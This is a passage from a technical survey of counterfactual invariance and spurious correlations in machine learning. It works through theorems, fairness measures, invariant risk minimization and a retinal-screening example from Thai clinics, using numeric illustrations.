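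Additivity is a strong assumption for a yes-or-no label. It means being a book review adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of being helpful, whatever the review's topic.

### Reviews with a shifted association

Veitch and colleagues used the Amazon reviews again to test the theorem's practical value. P(Y = Z) was 0.3 in both training sets. They made test sets in which it ranged up to 0.8, keeping the two labels equally common.

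A rule that ignores the text and always predicts the opposite of Z is right 70% of the time when P(Y = Z) = 0.3, but only 20% of the time when P(Y = Z) = 0.8. In an anti-causal problem, an invariant predictor with 65% accuracy would be less accurate than this rule on the training distribution, where P(Y = Z) = 0.3, but it would still be right 65% of the time at 0.8. Invariance therefore improves accuracy over this rule only if the association shifts enough to bring P(Y = Z) above 0.35.

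Models trained in the ordinary way relied on sentiment, and their accuracy fell steeply as the association reversed. They did worse than chance at 0.8 when predicting whether a review was helpful, but their accuracy stayed at roughly 80% or above when predicting whether the product was tagged as clothing. This is probably because the words of a review usually reveal what the product is, so sentiment adds little.

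In both problems, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust models. They were somewhat less accurate at 0.3, where using sentiment helps, and more accurate when the association had changed. Theorem 4.2 predicts this result for the clothing tag. The theorem does not clearly apply to the helpfulness problem, because the separate vote thresholds don't ensure additive effects, so it doesn't fully explain the penalty's success there.

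Choosing when to stop ordinary training did not give the same robustness in Tan and colleagues' data on clinical notes and hate speech. Even at the stopping point that was best for the shifted test data, worst-group accuracy was well below its level on unshifted data.

### The worst case, and what invariance can cost

Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with each other, so a predictor that uses Z might still do better than all of them. Veitch and colleagues therefore ask which predictor has the lowest worst-case loss across the causally compatible distributions. This minimax predictor is a natural choice for a developer who knows only that the new data come from one of these distributions.

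By their Theorem 4.4, the best invariant predictor is not minimax in general, but it is if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and Z and the label overlap. Overlap means that every value of Z in the data occurs with at least two different labels.

The proof works by reversing the association. Suppose a predictor does better than the best invariant one because it exploits Z. It must do better on some combinations of Z and label, such as negated contradictions. A different selection rule could make those combinations rare and make cases with the same Z but a different label common, and the predictor does worse on those cases. Overlap is necessary because selection can only change how common existing cases are. If every negated pair were a contradiction, no selection rule could produce a negated entailment, so relying on negation would be safe.

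When the association is not purely spurious, an invariant predictor may have to ignore the input completely. For example, let the label Y and the factor Z each be 0 or 1, and let the input be X = AND(Y, Z), which is 1 only if both are 1. The label causes the input, so the problem is anti-causal. Setting Z to 0 makes X equal 0, and setting Z to 1 makes X equal Y. When Y is 1, changing Z from 0 to 1 therefore changes X from 0 to 1, and an invariant predictor must give both inputs the same output. These are the only values X can take, so the best the predictor can do is always predict the overall frequency of Y = 1.

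Yet Y = 1 whenever X = 1, in every domain and whatever the association between Y and Z. If the two labels are equally common, an invariant predictor is right half the time, while predicting Y = X is right 65% of the time when P(Y = Z) = 0.3 and 90% when it is 0.8. Predicting Y = X never does worse than the invariant predictor, and does better if Y and Z are ever both 1.

So invariance can discard information that is useful everywhere, as it might with Adam Sandler's name in the earlier film example. A developer who cares only about accuracy on new data has no reason to give up such information, but someone who requires invariance for its own sake, perhaps because Z is a protected attribute, may accept the loss.

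### Why no single constraint suits every data set

Many training methods impose one fixed independence on every problem. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no such method can work for all data sets. They consider the hidden features of the input that cause the label, and ask which independence from Z these features show. The answer depends on how Z and the label are linked:

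| Link between Z and the label | Independent of Z overall? | Independent of Z given the label? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Hospital, in detecting tumors |
| The label causes Z | No | Yes | Negation words in MNLI |
| Common cause | Yes | No | Demographic group, in detecting toxic comments |
| Selection | No | Yes | Simulated data only |

Neither independence holds in every row. Kaur and colleagues also prove that if a predictor violates an independence that these features satisfy, its loss is higher on some distributions than on others. A method that always imposes the same independence must therefore fail on some data sets, even when there is only one spurious factor.

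In their graph for MNLI, features of the input cause the label, which causes the negation, whereas in Veitch and colleagues' graph the label causes the text. Both graphs lead to the conditional constraint.

Kaur and colleagues used photographs of toys in five categories to test the effect of wrong constraints. Lighting was strongly associated with category in the two training sources but not in the test data. The label causes Z here, and the sources contain different toys, so the correct constraint applies within each combination of label and source.

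| Independence from lighting imposed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 65.5% |
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each source | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and source | 85.4% |

Even the wrong constraints outperformed ordinary training, which was given no record of the lighting. But accuracy dropped below 40% when the researchers increased the weight of the penalty that applied only within sources, while the correct penalty gave stable results at every weight they tried. They tuned all the methods on validation data that resembled the test data, and a developer facing an unknown shift would not have such data.

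A developer can check from the data whether Z and the label are associated. Distinguishing the other three rows usually requires knowing how the data arose, though Kaur and colleagues give special conditions under which data from several sources are enough.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the constraint automatically from three candidate independences, using a record of each example's source in place of Z. They reason that a model can satisfy the right constraint and still predict well, but loses useful information if it satisfies a wrong one. During training, their method gradually shifts weight to the constraint that the model violates least. On simulated data from published causal networks, it chose the right constraint in 75–95% of runs, depending on the network.

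They then used images of handwritten digits to compare it with fixed constraints. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. Color matched the label in 90% of cases in one training source and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of the test data.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% |
| Fixed constraint, wrong for this problem (IRM) | 21.3% |
| Fixed constraint, right for this problem (CIRCE) | 10.3% |
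| Constraint chosen from the data | 45.2% |

These results only partly support Kaur and colleagues. The wrong constraint did worse than ordinary training, as expected, but the right one did even worse. A model that used only color would score 10%, so the model with the right constraint had apparently learned little else. Behnam and Wang attribute its poor performance to a penalty too weak to overcome the color shortcut within their training budget. Even their own method did worse than random guessing, although they had chosen its penalty weight using the test data.

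On three collections of ordinary images, their method beat ordinary training by two to four percentage points on average, while the fixed constraints did not consistently improve performance. In these experiments they trained only the final layers on top of a frozen, pretrained network. When they trained the whole network, in a single comparison on photographs, their method no longer had an advantage, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for ordinary training.

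## Two binary variables: independence without invariance

A developer who has recorded Z can check whether a model's predictions satisfy the right independence condition. But a model can pass this check and still change its output in every case when Z changes, as in the earlier two-coin example. Fawkes and Evans extend that example to work out how much can be inferred about invariance from independence.

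Suppose that Z and a model's output are each 0 or 1, that Z influences the output, and that nothing influences both. Every case then belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Output if Z = 0 | Output if Z = 1 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Same as Z | 0 | 1 | No |
| Opposite of Z | 1 | 0 | No |

Nobody can observe a case's type, because each case has only one value of Z. A case with Z = 0 and output 0 could be "always 0" or "same as Z".

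Now suppose that the output is 0 half the time for each value of Z, so that the output and Z are perfectly independent. Here are three of the ways in which 1,000 cases could produce these data:

| Always 0 | Always 1 | Same as Z | Opposite of Z | Invariant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

If Z is split evenly within each type, all three rows give 250 cases for each combination of Z and output. The share of cases whose output would stay the same if Z changed can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Neither a larger sample nor an experiment that set Z at random would narrow this range, because each case would still be observed under only one value of Z.

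By the same reasoning, if the model outputs 1 for a share q₀ of cases with Z = 0 and q₁ of cases with Z = 1, the invariant share lies between |q₀ + q₁ − 1| and 1 − |q₀ − q₁|. For rates of 30% and 70%, that is between 0 and 60%. A penalty that made the output independent of Z by moving both rates to 50% would raise the upper limit to 100% but leave the lower limit at 0, so the model could be invariant in every case or in none.

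The minimum share of invariant cases is higher when one output is rare. If the model outputs 1 for 5% of cases in both groups, at least 90% of cases must be invariant. But the other 10% could include every case with an output of 1.

### Why more independences do not help

Fawkes and Evans's Proposition 4.4 extends the result to any number of recorded variables. No set of independences among them implies any bound on the invariant share. The proof adds unrelated variables to the binary example. Proposition 4.5 shows similarly that no set of independences implies that a predictor is invariant, unless the predictor is constant.

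Recording more variables can still expose a failure of invariance. In the coin example, the output is 1 when the two coins differ. Anyone who recorded the second coin would see that the output depends entirely on Z among cases where that coin landed heads. But there could always be another unrecorded variable that hides a failure in the same way.

By Proposition 4.4, invariant models also have measure zero among the discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, so a model drawn at random would have zero probability of being invariant. In the binary example, invariance requires the last two types to have no members. This result is weaker than it may appear, because developers don't draw predictors at random and because it concerns only perfect invariance. If the number of "always 0" cases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 500, a tenth of the draws would still give an invariant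 share of 90% or more.

Proposition 4.6 describes which predictors can be invariant. In almost all models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses no variable that Z influences, directly or indirectly. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a predictor uses a variable D that Z influences. There must be two values of D that give different outputs when the other inputs stay the same.
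2. In some causal model, changing Z switches D between those two values, so the predictor is not invariant in that model.
3. Invariance is a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. Such an equation holds either everywhere or almost nowhere, and step 2 rules out "everywhere".

Fawkes and Evans give one exception, in which X is a number from 0 to 3 and changing Z adds or subtracts 2. Z influences X but never changes whether X is odd or even, so a predictor that uses only this property is invariant. If changing Z had any chance of changing X by 1, the predictor would no longer be invariant.

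If Z influences every input variable, only constant predictors are invariant in almost all models. Whether this applies to text depends on how one divides the text into variables. In the suffix test on product reviews, Z changed only the endings of two common words. A predictor that ignores these endings is a rare exception if the whole text is one variable, but an ordinary case if words and endings are separate variables, because Z does not influence the words. The proposition still suggests that invariance is unachievable if Z has even a small influence on everything a writer might say.

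### The reply from experiments

Veitch and colleagues already described this gap in 2021 and gave two reasons for it. First, invariance concerns individual cases, while the signature concerns distributions. Second, predictions can be independent of Z even though Z influences them. This can happen if the training data lack some values of Z. A model trained only on reviews of Mexican and Indian restaurants might treat those two alike but still change its predictions for Polish ones. It can also happen if the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the input.

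They consider this gap a fundamental restriction of observational data, and they respond with an experiment, the suffix test, in which very few predictions changed when the matching penalty was used.

In the anti-causal graph, the penalty might work better than the theory guarantees. Suppose the association is purely spurious, and a model satisfies the conditional signature because its reactions to Z cancel out. If we keep the part of each review that Z does not affect and replace the rest with the corresponding part of a random positive review, the model's average loss stays the same, because the unaffected part has the same distribution in positive and negative reviews with the same label. Averaging the model's predictions over many such replacements gives an invariant predictor whose loss is no higher. Reactions that cancel therefore do not lower the loss, so training is not pushed to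 create them, or to remove any that arise by accident.

A simulation by Quinzan and colleagues gives a less favorable result. The input was a single number, the sum of Z, the label and noise, so no part of it was free of Z. When they doubled the weight of Veitch and colleagues' penalty, the average variance of predictions when Z changed rose from 1.71 to 1.88, a difference within the spread between runs.

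### Which common causes need a record

The 2021 method needs no record of a common cause that links Z only to the label, but it discards useful information if a common cause links Z to the unaffected part of the input. Product type could be such a cause. Suppose that readers find a review helpful exactly when it compares the product with similar ones. Book reviews contain such comparisons more often, and they are also more often positive. Within each product type, sentiment and comparisons are unrelated. Here are 1,000 reviews:

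| | Reviews | With a comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, positive | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Books, negative | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Other products, positive | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Other products, negative | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| All positive | 500 | 310 | 62% |
| All negative | 500 | 190 | 38% |

A predictor that outputs "helpful" whenever it finds a comparison is always right. It is also invariant, since changing a review's sentiment would not add or remove a comparison. Yet it outputs "helpful" for 62% of positive reviews and 38% of negative ones, so it incurs the marginal penalty.

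A model that satisfied the marginal signature would have to get at least 12% of these reviews wrong. It could satisfy the signature by outputting "not helpful" for 120 of the positive reviews with a comparison, which would leave 190 "helpful" outputs in each group. But this model would treat some positive reviews differently from negative ones because they are positive, so its output would be independent of sentiment but not invariant to it. Veitch and colleagues warn about this effect of an omitted common cause. In this example, the marginal penalty would push a model away from invariance.

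The remedy is to require independence within each product type. This is a case of Fawkes and Evans's general signature,

f(X) ⊥ Z | S

for any valid adjustment set S. Formally, S is valid if averaging over it recovers the effect of an intervention:

P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σₛ P(f(X) = y | Z = z, S = s) × P(S = s).

In a causal graph, S must block every path between Z and the prediction except the causal paths, whose arrows all point from Z toward the prediction. S must also exclude the variables along those causal paths and anything they influence.

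Product type meets both conditions here. A developer could compute the marginal penalty separately for books and for other products, and the perfect predictor would then have a penalty of zero. Training requires each review's product type, but the finished model needs only the text. In an anti-causal problem, the label already belongs to the adjustment set, so the developer would compare predictions among reviews with the same label and product type.

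The second condition matters because adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a failure of invariance. Suppose positive sentiment makes reviews longer and a model gives longer reviews higher scores. Among reviews of equal length, its scores may be independent of sentiment, but changing a review's sentiment would still change its length and therefore its score.

### A sufficient criterion, and what it leaves to use

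Quinzan and colleagues look for an independence that guarantees invariance. They define a predictor as invariant with respect to a set of recorded variables V if, among cases with the same values of V, its outputs would have the same distribution whatever value an intervention gave Z. Fawkes and Evans show that this definition is equivalent to Veitch and colleagues' if V contains all the predictor's inputs.

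The theorem says that a predictor is invariant in this sense if its outputs are independent of Z and V together, given S. It assumes that:

- the causal graph is known;
- S is recorded, and is a valid adjustment set for Z and V jointly;
- for each variable in V other than Z, all its direct causes are in V or are Z itself, apart from a noise term;
- each of these variables is an *injective* function of its noise, meaning that once the values of its causes are fixed, different noise always gives a different value.

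Injectivity makes the counterfactual computable in principle. Suppose a review's length is 100 words, plus 50 if it is positive, plus noise. If a positive review has 170 words, the noise must be 20, so the review would have had 120 words if it had been negative. The binary example lacks this property because an output of 0 with Z = 0 fits two types, which would give different outputs if Z were 1.

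In a 2023 version of their paper, Quinzan and colleagues call the assumption strong and untestable, and add that any method claiming to guarantee invariance from observational data needs assumptions at least comparably strong. In the published version, they point out that injectivity holds in the widely used models with additive noise.

When all of a predictor's inputs are in V or S, the required independence means that the predictor can use only S. Among cases with the same S, the output is a function of V, but it must also be independent of V. A function of V can be independent of V only if it is constant, so the output must be the same for all cases with the same S.

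In their experiment on income data, for example, the task was to predict whether a person's income was above a threshold, with invariance to gender and age. V included marital status, education and work, and S consisted of race and nationality. A predictor that fully met the requirement would have to ignore education and work and predict income from race and nationality alone.

In their graph, race and nationality are also the only inputs that gender and age do not influence. The simplest way to guarantee invariance is to use only such inputs, as *Counterfactual Fairness* proposed in 2017. When the penalty made the predictor almost perfectly invariant, its accuracy was about the same as with this method, as one would expect.

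The criterion also rules out some useful invariant predictors. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) considers a variable X = αZ + noise. A developer who knows α can subtract αZ and use the noise, which stays the same when Z changes. The resulting predictor is invariant, but it violates Quinzan and colleagues' requirement because X and Z determine the noise. Their theorem assumes that the noise can be recovered, and here recovering it allows a more informative predictor than the theorem does.

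Training with their kernel-based penalty brings a predictor closer to the required independence but does not fully achieve it. They report that driving the penalty to zero usually makes the predictor too inaccurate to be useful, which fits the argument above.

They tested the method mostly on simulated data, where they could compute every counterfactual. For each case, they changed Z many times and took the variance of the predictions, then averaged this variance over all cases. It is zero for an invariant predictor. These are the results of one simulation:

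| Method | Squared error (× 1,000) | Variance when Z changes (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 0.0006 | 5.60 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 2.77 | 0.14 |
| Only inputs that Z does not influence | 4.59 | 0 |
| Those inputs plus estimated noise | 3.97 | 2.62 |

The penalty gave a better compromise than either alternative. The last method did not produce invariance because it assumes additive noise, but the size of the noise in this simulation depended on Z.

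The results were weaker in another simulation, where raising the weight from 0.001 to 1 reduced the variance by only 11%, from 0.055 to 0.049, and increased the squared error almost 300-fold. Much larger weights did bring the variance close to zero.

In a third simulation, a predictor trained without Z still had a variance of 0.0090 because another input carried Z's influence. With a penalty weight of 1, the variance was 0.0004. Training on extra copies of each case with different values of Z reduced the variance to about 0.003. The penalty reduced it further, but with a far higher squared error.

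### Fairness measures

Fairness researchers have debated the same distinction, between demographic parity (independence from a protected attribute) and counterfactual fairness (invariance to it). Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are basically equivalent, since a trivial change can make any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair.

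Silva (2024) gives a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. In it, everyone takes a test, and the scores in each of two groups follow a bell curve. The predictor is the number of standard deviations a person's score is above or below their own group's average. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity.

Each person has a score that they *would* have had in the other group. Let ρ be the correlation between the two scores. Someone who is 2 standard deviations above the mean in their own group would be expected to be 2ρ standard deviations above the mean in the other group, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) around that value. If ρ is 0.5, this person's expected position falls from 2 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is exactly 1. No data can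 reveal ρ, because we never observe both scores for the same person.

Silva accepts that parity implies fairness under strong causal assumptions. For example, the implication holds for linear predictors if the score is the group's effect plus noise that would stay the same if the person's group changed. But no experiment could distinguish this case from one in which each person has separate noise for each group.

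The implication from fairness to parity is safer, though it also needs assumptions. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of university admissions without confounding. In such a model, a difference in admission rates between men and women refutes counterfactual fairness, but equal rates would not confirm it.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add assumptions that make the implication run both ways. They assume that the association between Z and the label is purely spurious, that Z has no common cause with the other variables, and that the causal graph is *faithful*, which means that no causal effects happen to cancel out exactly. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to a different measure in each of three situations:

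| Source of the association | Equivalent measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Z affects the recorded label but not the true one | Demographic parity: f(X) ⊥ Z | Race affects whether a crime is prosecuted, but not whether someone commits it |
| Z and the label affect who enters the data | Equalized odds: f(X) ⊥ Z \| Y | Social status and disease both affect who gets a laboratory test |
| Z and the other inputs affect who enters the data | Calibration: Y ⊥ Z \| f(X) | A bank has repayment records only for its own customers |

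They tested this on income data with a simulated protected attribute. They trained an ordinary predictor that took Z as an input, then averaged its predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1, weighted by how common each value was. If the association is purely spurious, this average is invariant, because the ordinary predictor needs only Z and the part of the input that Z doesn't affect, and averaging removes Z.

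In each situation, the gap between groups on the matching measure was at most 0.004, while the gaps on the other two measures ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. With errors in the recorded label, the averaged predictor was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). These results confirm that a fair predictor shows the matching independence. They do not test the disputed converse, that a predictor showing the matching independence is fair.

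The reverse implication rests largely on faithfulness, and training may undermine that assumption. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence in unadjusted data. But a penalty adjusts the predictor until its dependence on Z disappears, which can happen because one influence of Z offsets another. Silva describes forcing parity in a linear model as akin to creating an unfaithful distribution. The earlier argument that a model gains nothing from cancellation offers some reassurance, but it applies only to the anti-causal graph with a purely spurious association.

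*DISCO* (2025) proves, for its causal graph, that if predictions are independent of the bias variables given the label, two average effects are zero: the label's effect on the prediction through those variables, and the part of the association that comes from confounding. This guarantee about averages may be all a developer needs for some purposes, such as equal error rates across groups.

### Generated counterfactuals as a test

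A developer who could produce X(z) for each case would not need to infer invariance from independence. In their chest X-ray study, Ibrahim and colleagues try to do this with an image generator. For each real image, the generator infers the noise, which stands for everything about the patient that the causal graph does not name. It then sets sex or age to a new value and produces a new image with the same noise. A developer can compare the classifier's predictions for the two images directly, without needing a diagnosis.

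The method detects deliberately introduced bias. Ibrahim and colleagues made models increasingly biased in nine steps, by adding to the scores of female patients or by removing training images so that sex or age became associated with disease. Across three runs, the average loss over generated images rose in a mean of 8.7 of the nine steps, while the ordinary loss rose in 6.3.

The results for a single model are harder to interpret. On a second data set, the share of changed decisions rose from 14.3% without deliberate bias to 15.8% for the model with the strongest sex bias from its training data and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. Most of the changes therefore occurred even without deliberate bias, and they may reflect real reliance on age and sex, errors by the generator, or both.

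The result of the test also depends on what is held fixed. The graph treats lung size as a separate cause of the image, and the generator keeps it constant when it changes a patient's sex. Women have smaller lungs than men on average, so the same patient would probably have had lungs of a different size if their sex had been different. A classifier that used lung size as a clue to sex could therefore pass this test without being counterfactually invariant to sex.

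Even perfectly realistic generated images would not remove the basic uncertainty. Researchers can check whether a generator's images of 60-year-old women look like real X-rays of such women, but not whether a particular image shows what a particular man's X-ray would have looked like if he had been a woman. Two generators could match the real images equally well and still pair them differently, just as the three sets of 1,000 cases produced the same data. Generated counterfactuals therefore test invariance directly only if the generator's causal model is right.

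## Eye photographs from several clinics: clinic labels in place of the spurious factor

The methods so far require a value of Z for each example, even if that value comes from a star rating or a list of negation words. Developers of medical software often don't know what Z is or what value it takes, but they usually know which clinic each example came from.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a Google system that screens retinal photographs for the disease. They observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics in Thailand.

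Wang and Veitch use this deployment as their main example. Room lighting varied, some cameras had deteriorated, and nurses were inconsistent in using eye drops that widen the pupil. These factors affect the photograph but not the disease. They could still become associated with the disease, for instance if staff more often left the light on for patients with poor eyesight.

The problems in Thailand were mostly refusals to give a result. Beede, the lead researcher, explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the system could call blurred or partly dark photographs "ungradable". MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images, and that nurses had often taken the photographs in poor light. The results the system did give seem to have been good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy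 screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease at nine Thai sites, against 93.5% for retina specialists. These figures pool all the sites, so they don't show whether accuracy varied between them. Wang and Veitch did not train a model on the Thai photographs, and they describe their example as idealized.

Some of these factors, such as the camera model, are easy to record. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in photographs from Thailand's national screening program, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. But a developer may not think to record room lighting until the system is in use. The clinic's name usually comes with the data. Wang and Veitch ask what a developer can achieve with only this environment label, E.

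### Sources that differ only in a common cause

Wang and Veitch keep the 2021 definition of counterfactual invariance but use Z for all the spurious factors together, and the developer doesn't have to identify any of them. The part of a photograph that Z doesn't affect includes features such as a damaged blood vessel, which would be there in any light.

They then define which differences between sources they allow. Let U be an unrecorded common cause of Z and the label. All sources share one causal model, P₀, and differ only in how common each value of U is:

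P_e(X, Y) = Σᵤ P₀(X, Y | U = u) × P_e(U = u),

where P_e is the distribution in source e. (If U is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) They call such sources *causally invariant with spurious associations*, or CISA.

Suppose older patients are more likely to have retinopathy, and staff are more likely to leave the light on for them. Lighting and disease will then be associated at a clinic that sees both old and young patients, but not at one where all the patients are old. The chance that a patient with retinopathy has a damaged vessel is the same at both clinics.

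U must not be a common cause of the label and the unaffected part. Age might not meet this requirement, because older people often have cloudier lenses, which also change the photograph. Wang and Veitch leave open how often real differences between sources fit their definition.

### Three causal structures

Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graphs fit the definition. Their Theorem 10 gives each family an independence signature for a representation φ(X), which is any summary of the input that a model could base its prediction on.

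| Structure | Example | Signature of an invariant representation |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Retinopathy and lighting both influence the photograph; the sources are clinics | φ(X) ⊥ E \| Y |
| Confounded outcome | A review's text influences whether readers find it helpful, and Z is how upbeat the writer is; the sources are product types | φ(X) ⊥ E |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease, and Z is patient demographics; the sources are hospitals | Y ⊥ E \| φ(X) |

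The signatures follow from the position of U, the only variable that E influences directly. In the first two structures, any association between U and the unaffected part must pass through the label, so the reasoning is the same as for the 2021 theorem. In the confounded-descendant structure, the unaffected part consists of the label's direct causes. U influences the label only through them, so once they are known, the source gives no further information about the label.

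Wang and Veitch state the last signature for every invariant representation, but it holds only for those that keep enough information. Suppose a risk factor raises the chance of a disease from 10% to 30%, and 50% of patients have the risk factor at one hospital and 80% at another. Among patients with the same risk factor status, the disease is equally common at both hospitals. A representation that discards the whole input is also invariant, but given that representation, the disease rate is 20% at the first hospital and 26% at the second. They wrongly assume in the proof that an independence given the whole unaffected part also holds given any function of it. The most predictive invariant representation satisfies the signature, so the signature can still be used in training.

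### Why a clinic label is not a lighting record

The first two signatures look like those of Veitch and colleagues, with E in place of Z. Wang and Veitch call this resemblance "deceptive", because the 2021 theorem assumes that Z is recorded.

A model can depend entirely on Z and still be independent of E given Y. Suppose that at each of two clinics, the light is on for 70% of patients with retinopathy and 30% of the others. A model that reports retinopathy whenever the light is on will do so for 70% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it at both clinics. The model therefore satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, even though its output depends only on the light. A penalty based on lighting records would penalize this model. A penalty based on clinic labels would do so only if the rates differed between clinics, for example if the second clinic had the light on for 40% of its patients with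 retinopathy.

Fawkes and Evans point out that independence from Z does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Using the clinic label E in place of Z adds a second problem, because independence from E does not guarantee independence from Z.

A clinic label can also reflect differences unrelated to Z. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, whatever the lighting. If half of the cases are severe at one clinic and a tenth at another, it will detect 82.5% of cases at the first and 72.5% at the second. A penalty would push the model to remove this difference, even though the model is already invariant to lighting. These clinics fall outside the CISA definition because the disease itself looks different at each, but a developer with only photographs, diagnoses and clinic names might not know that.

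The two theorems also cover different causal structures. The 2021 theorem includes associations that arise from selection, while CISA includes only those that arise from common causes. The confounded-descendant structure has no counterpart in the 2021 theorem.

As in the 2021 paper, the developer has to know the causal structure. Wang and Veitch cite a benchmark study in which methods that enforce φ(X) ⊥ E | Y consistently beat those that enforce φ(X) ⊥ E. They attribute this to the tasks' anti-causal structure.

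### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed another way to use source labels in 2019, invariant risk minimization (IRM). A model consists of a representation φ and a predictor w that turns the representation into a guess. IRM looks for a representation that allows the same w to be the best possible predictor in every source:

w minimizes the average loss of w(φ(X)) in source e, for every e.

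The idea is that the best weight for a spurious feature differs from source to source. If lighting predicts disease strongly at one clinic and weakly at another, no single predictor that uses lighting can be best at both.

In the confounded-descendant structure, IRM imposes a weaker version of the signature Y ⊥ E | φ(X). The signature requires the label's whole distribution given φ(X) to be the same in every source, while IRM requires only that the best predictor be the same.

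In the anti-causal structure, usually no useful representation satisfies IRM, because the best prediction depends on how common each label is. This frequency can change between clinics even if the unaffected part looks the same in every patient with the disease.

Wang and Veitch show this with a minimal version of the colored-digit test that Behnam and Wang also used. They replace each image with two values, a "shape" and a "color", each +1 or −1. The label is also +1 or −1, and it causes both. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every source, while the reliability of color varies. In the original version of the test, the two labels are equally common, and IRM correctly ignores color. Wang and Veitch made one label more common in some training sources than in others. The last column follows from Bayes' rule:

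| Source | Label is −1 | Color agrees with label | Chance that the label is +1 if the shape is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 80% | 96% |
| Training 3 | 70% | 85% | 56% |
| Training 4 | 30% | 95% | 88% |
| Test | 50% | 10% | 75% |

Shape is the right feature to use, but IRM excludes it because the best prediction from it differs between sources. Weighting each example by P₀(Y)/P_e(Y), where P₀(Y) is any fixed set of label frequencies, corrects this. All sources then have the same label frequencies, and the last column no longer varies between them. Wang and Veitch prove that IRM with this weighting is a relaxation of the anti-causal signature.

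They trained a model with each version. A positive output is a guess of +1, and a negative output is a guess of −1:

| Shape | Color | Output with IRM | Output with reweighted IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 |

With reweighting, the output depends almost entirely on shape, and the model gets 75% of the test cases right, the best any model using only shape can do. Without reweighting, changing the color can reverse the model's prediction, and the outputs in the table imply a test accuracy of 42.5%, worse than chance.

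Reweighting is harmful if the causal structure is different. In another experiment, shape caused the label, and the researchers varied how common each shape was. Ordinary IRM learned to use only shape. Reweighting changed the rate at which shape agreed with the label from 75% in every source to about 61% in two of them and 72% in the others. No useful feature was then stable, and the model output zero for every input.

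According to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM routinely balance the labels in this way, often without reporting it. Doing so amounts to assuming a different causal structure, though users may regard it as a technical detail.

For confounded-outcome problems, neither version works without a further assumption, such as the additive effects in Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 4.2.

### Performance at a new clinic

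What an invariant representation guarantees in a new source also depends on the structure.

In confounded-descendant problems, the best predictor based on the unaffected part is the same in every source, so a developer who finds it also has the best invariant predictor for new hospitals.

Confounded-outcome problems come with no guarantee, again unless effects are additive or the developer can make some similar assumption.

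Anti-causal problems are in between. The average loss among patients with the same label stays the same, so only the proportions of the labels matter:

loss at the new clinic = Σ_y P_new(Y = y) × (average loss among patients with label y).

Suppose a model with an invariant representation misses 20% of patients with retinopathy and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10% of patients have the disease, its error rate is 6.5%. At a new clinic where 30% have it, the error rate rises to 9.5%. Veitch and colleagues' guarantee for anti-causal problems required label frequencies to stay the same. When they change, we can calculate the new error rate as above, by weighting the model's two error rates by the new label frequencies. Wang and Veitch think label frequencies usually change little in practice, though they could differ considerably between a village screening program and a specialist hospital.

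All of this assumes that training has produced an invariant representation. A model can satisfy the signature in the training clinics without being invariant, as the model that relied on lighting did. The developer could instead train on artificially brightened and darkened photographs, but only after identifying lighting as the problem.

### How much the sources must differ

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study what training sources must be like for a developer to separate stable features from spurious ones. Their statistical results concern a simple linear model with normally distributed variables. The input is a list of d numbers. The stable information lies in k directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of the input numbers, and the other d − k directions are spurious. The label is a weighted sum of the stable features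 plus noise. In source e,

spurious features = μ(e) × Y + noise,

where μ(e) lists how strongly each spurious feature follows the label in that source.

In this model, stable features cause the label, and the label causes the spurious features. This is closer to the confounded-descendant structure than to the structure of the eye-photograph problem, so the results apply to the clinics only by analogy.

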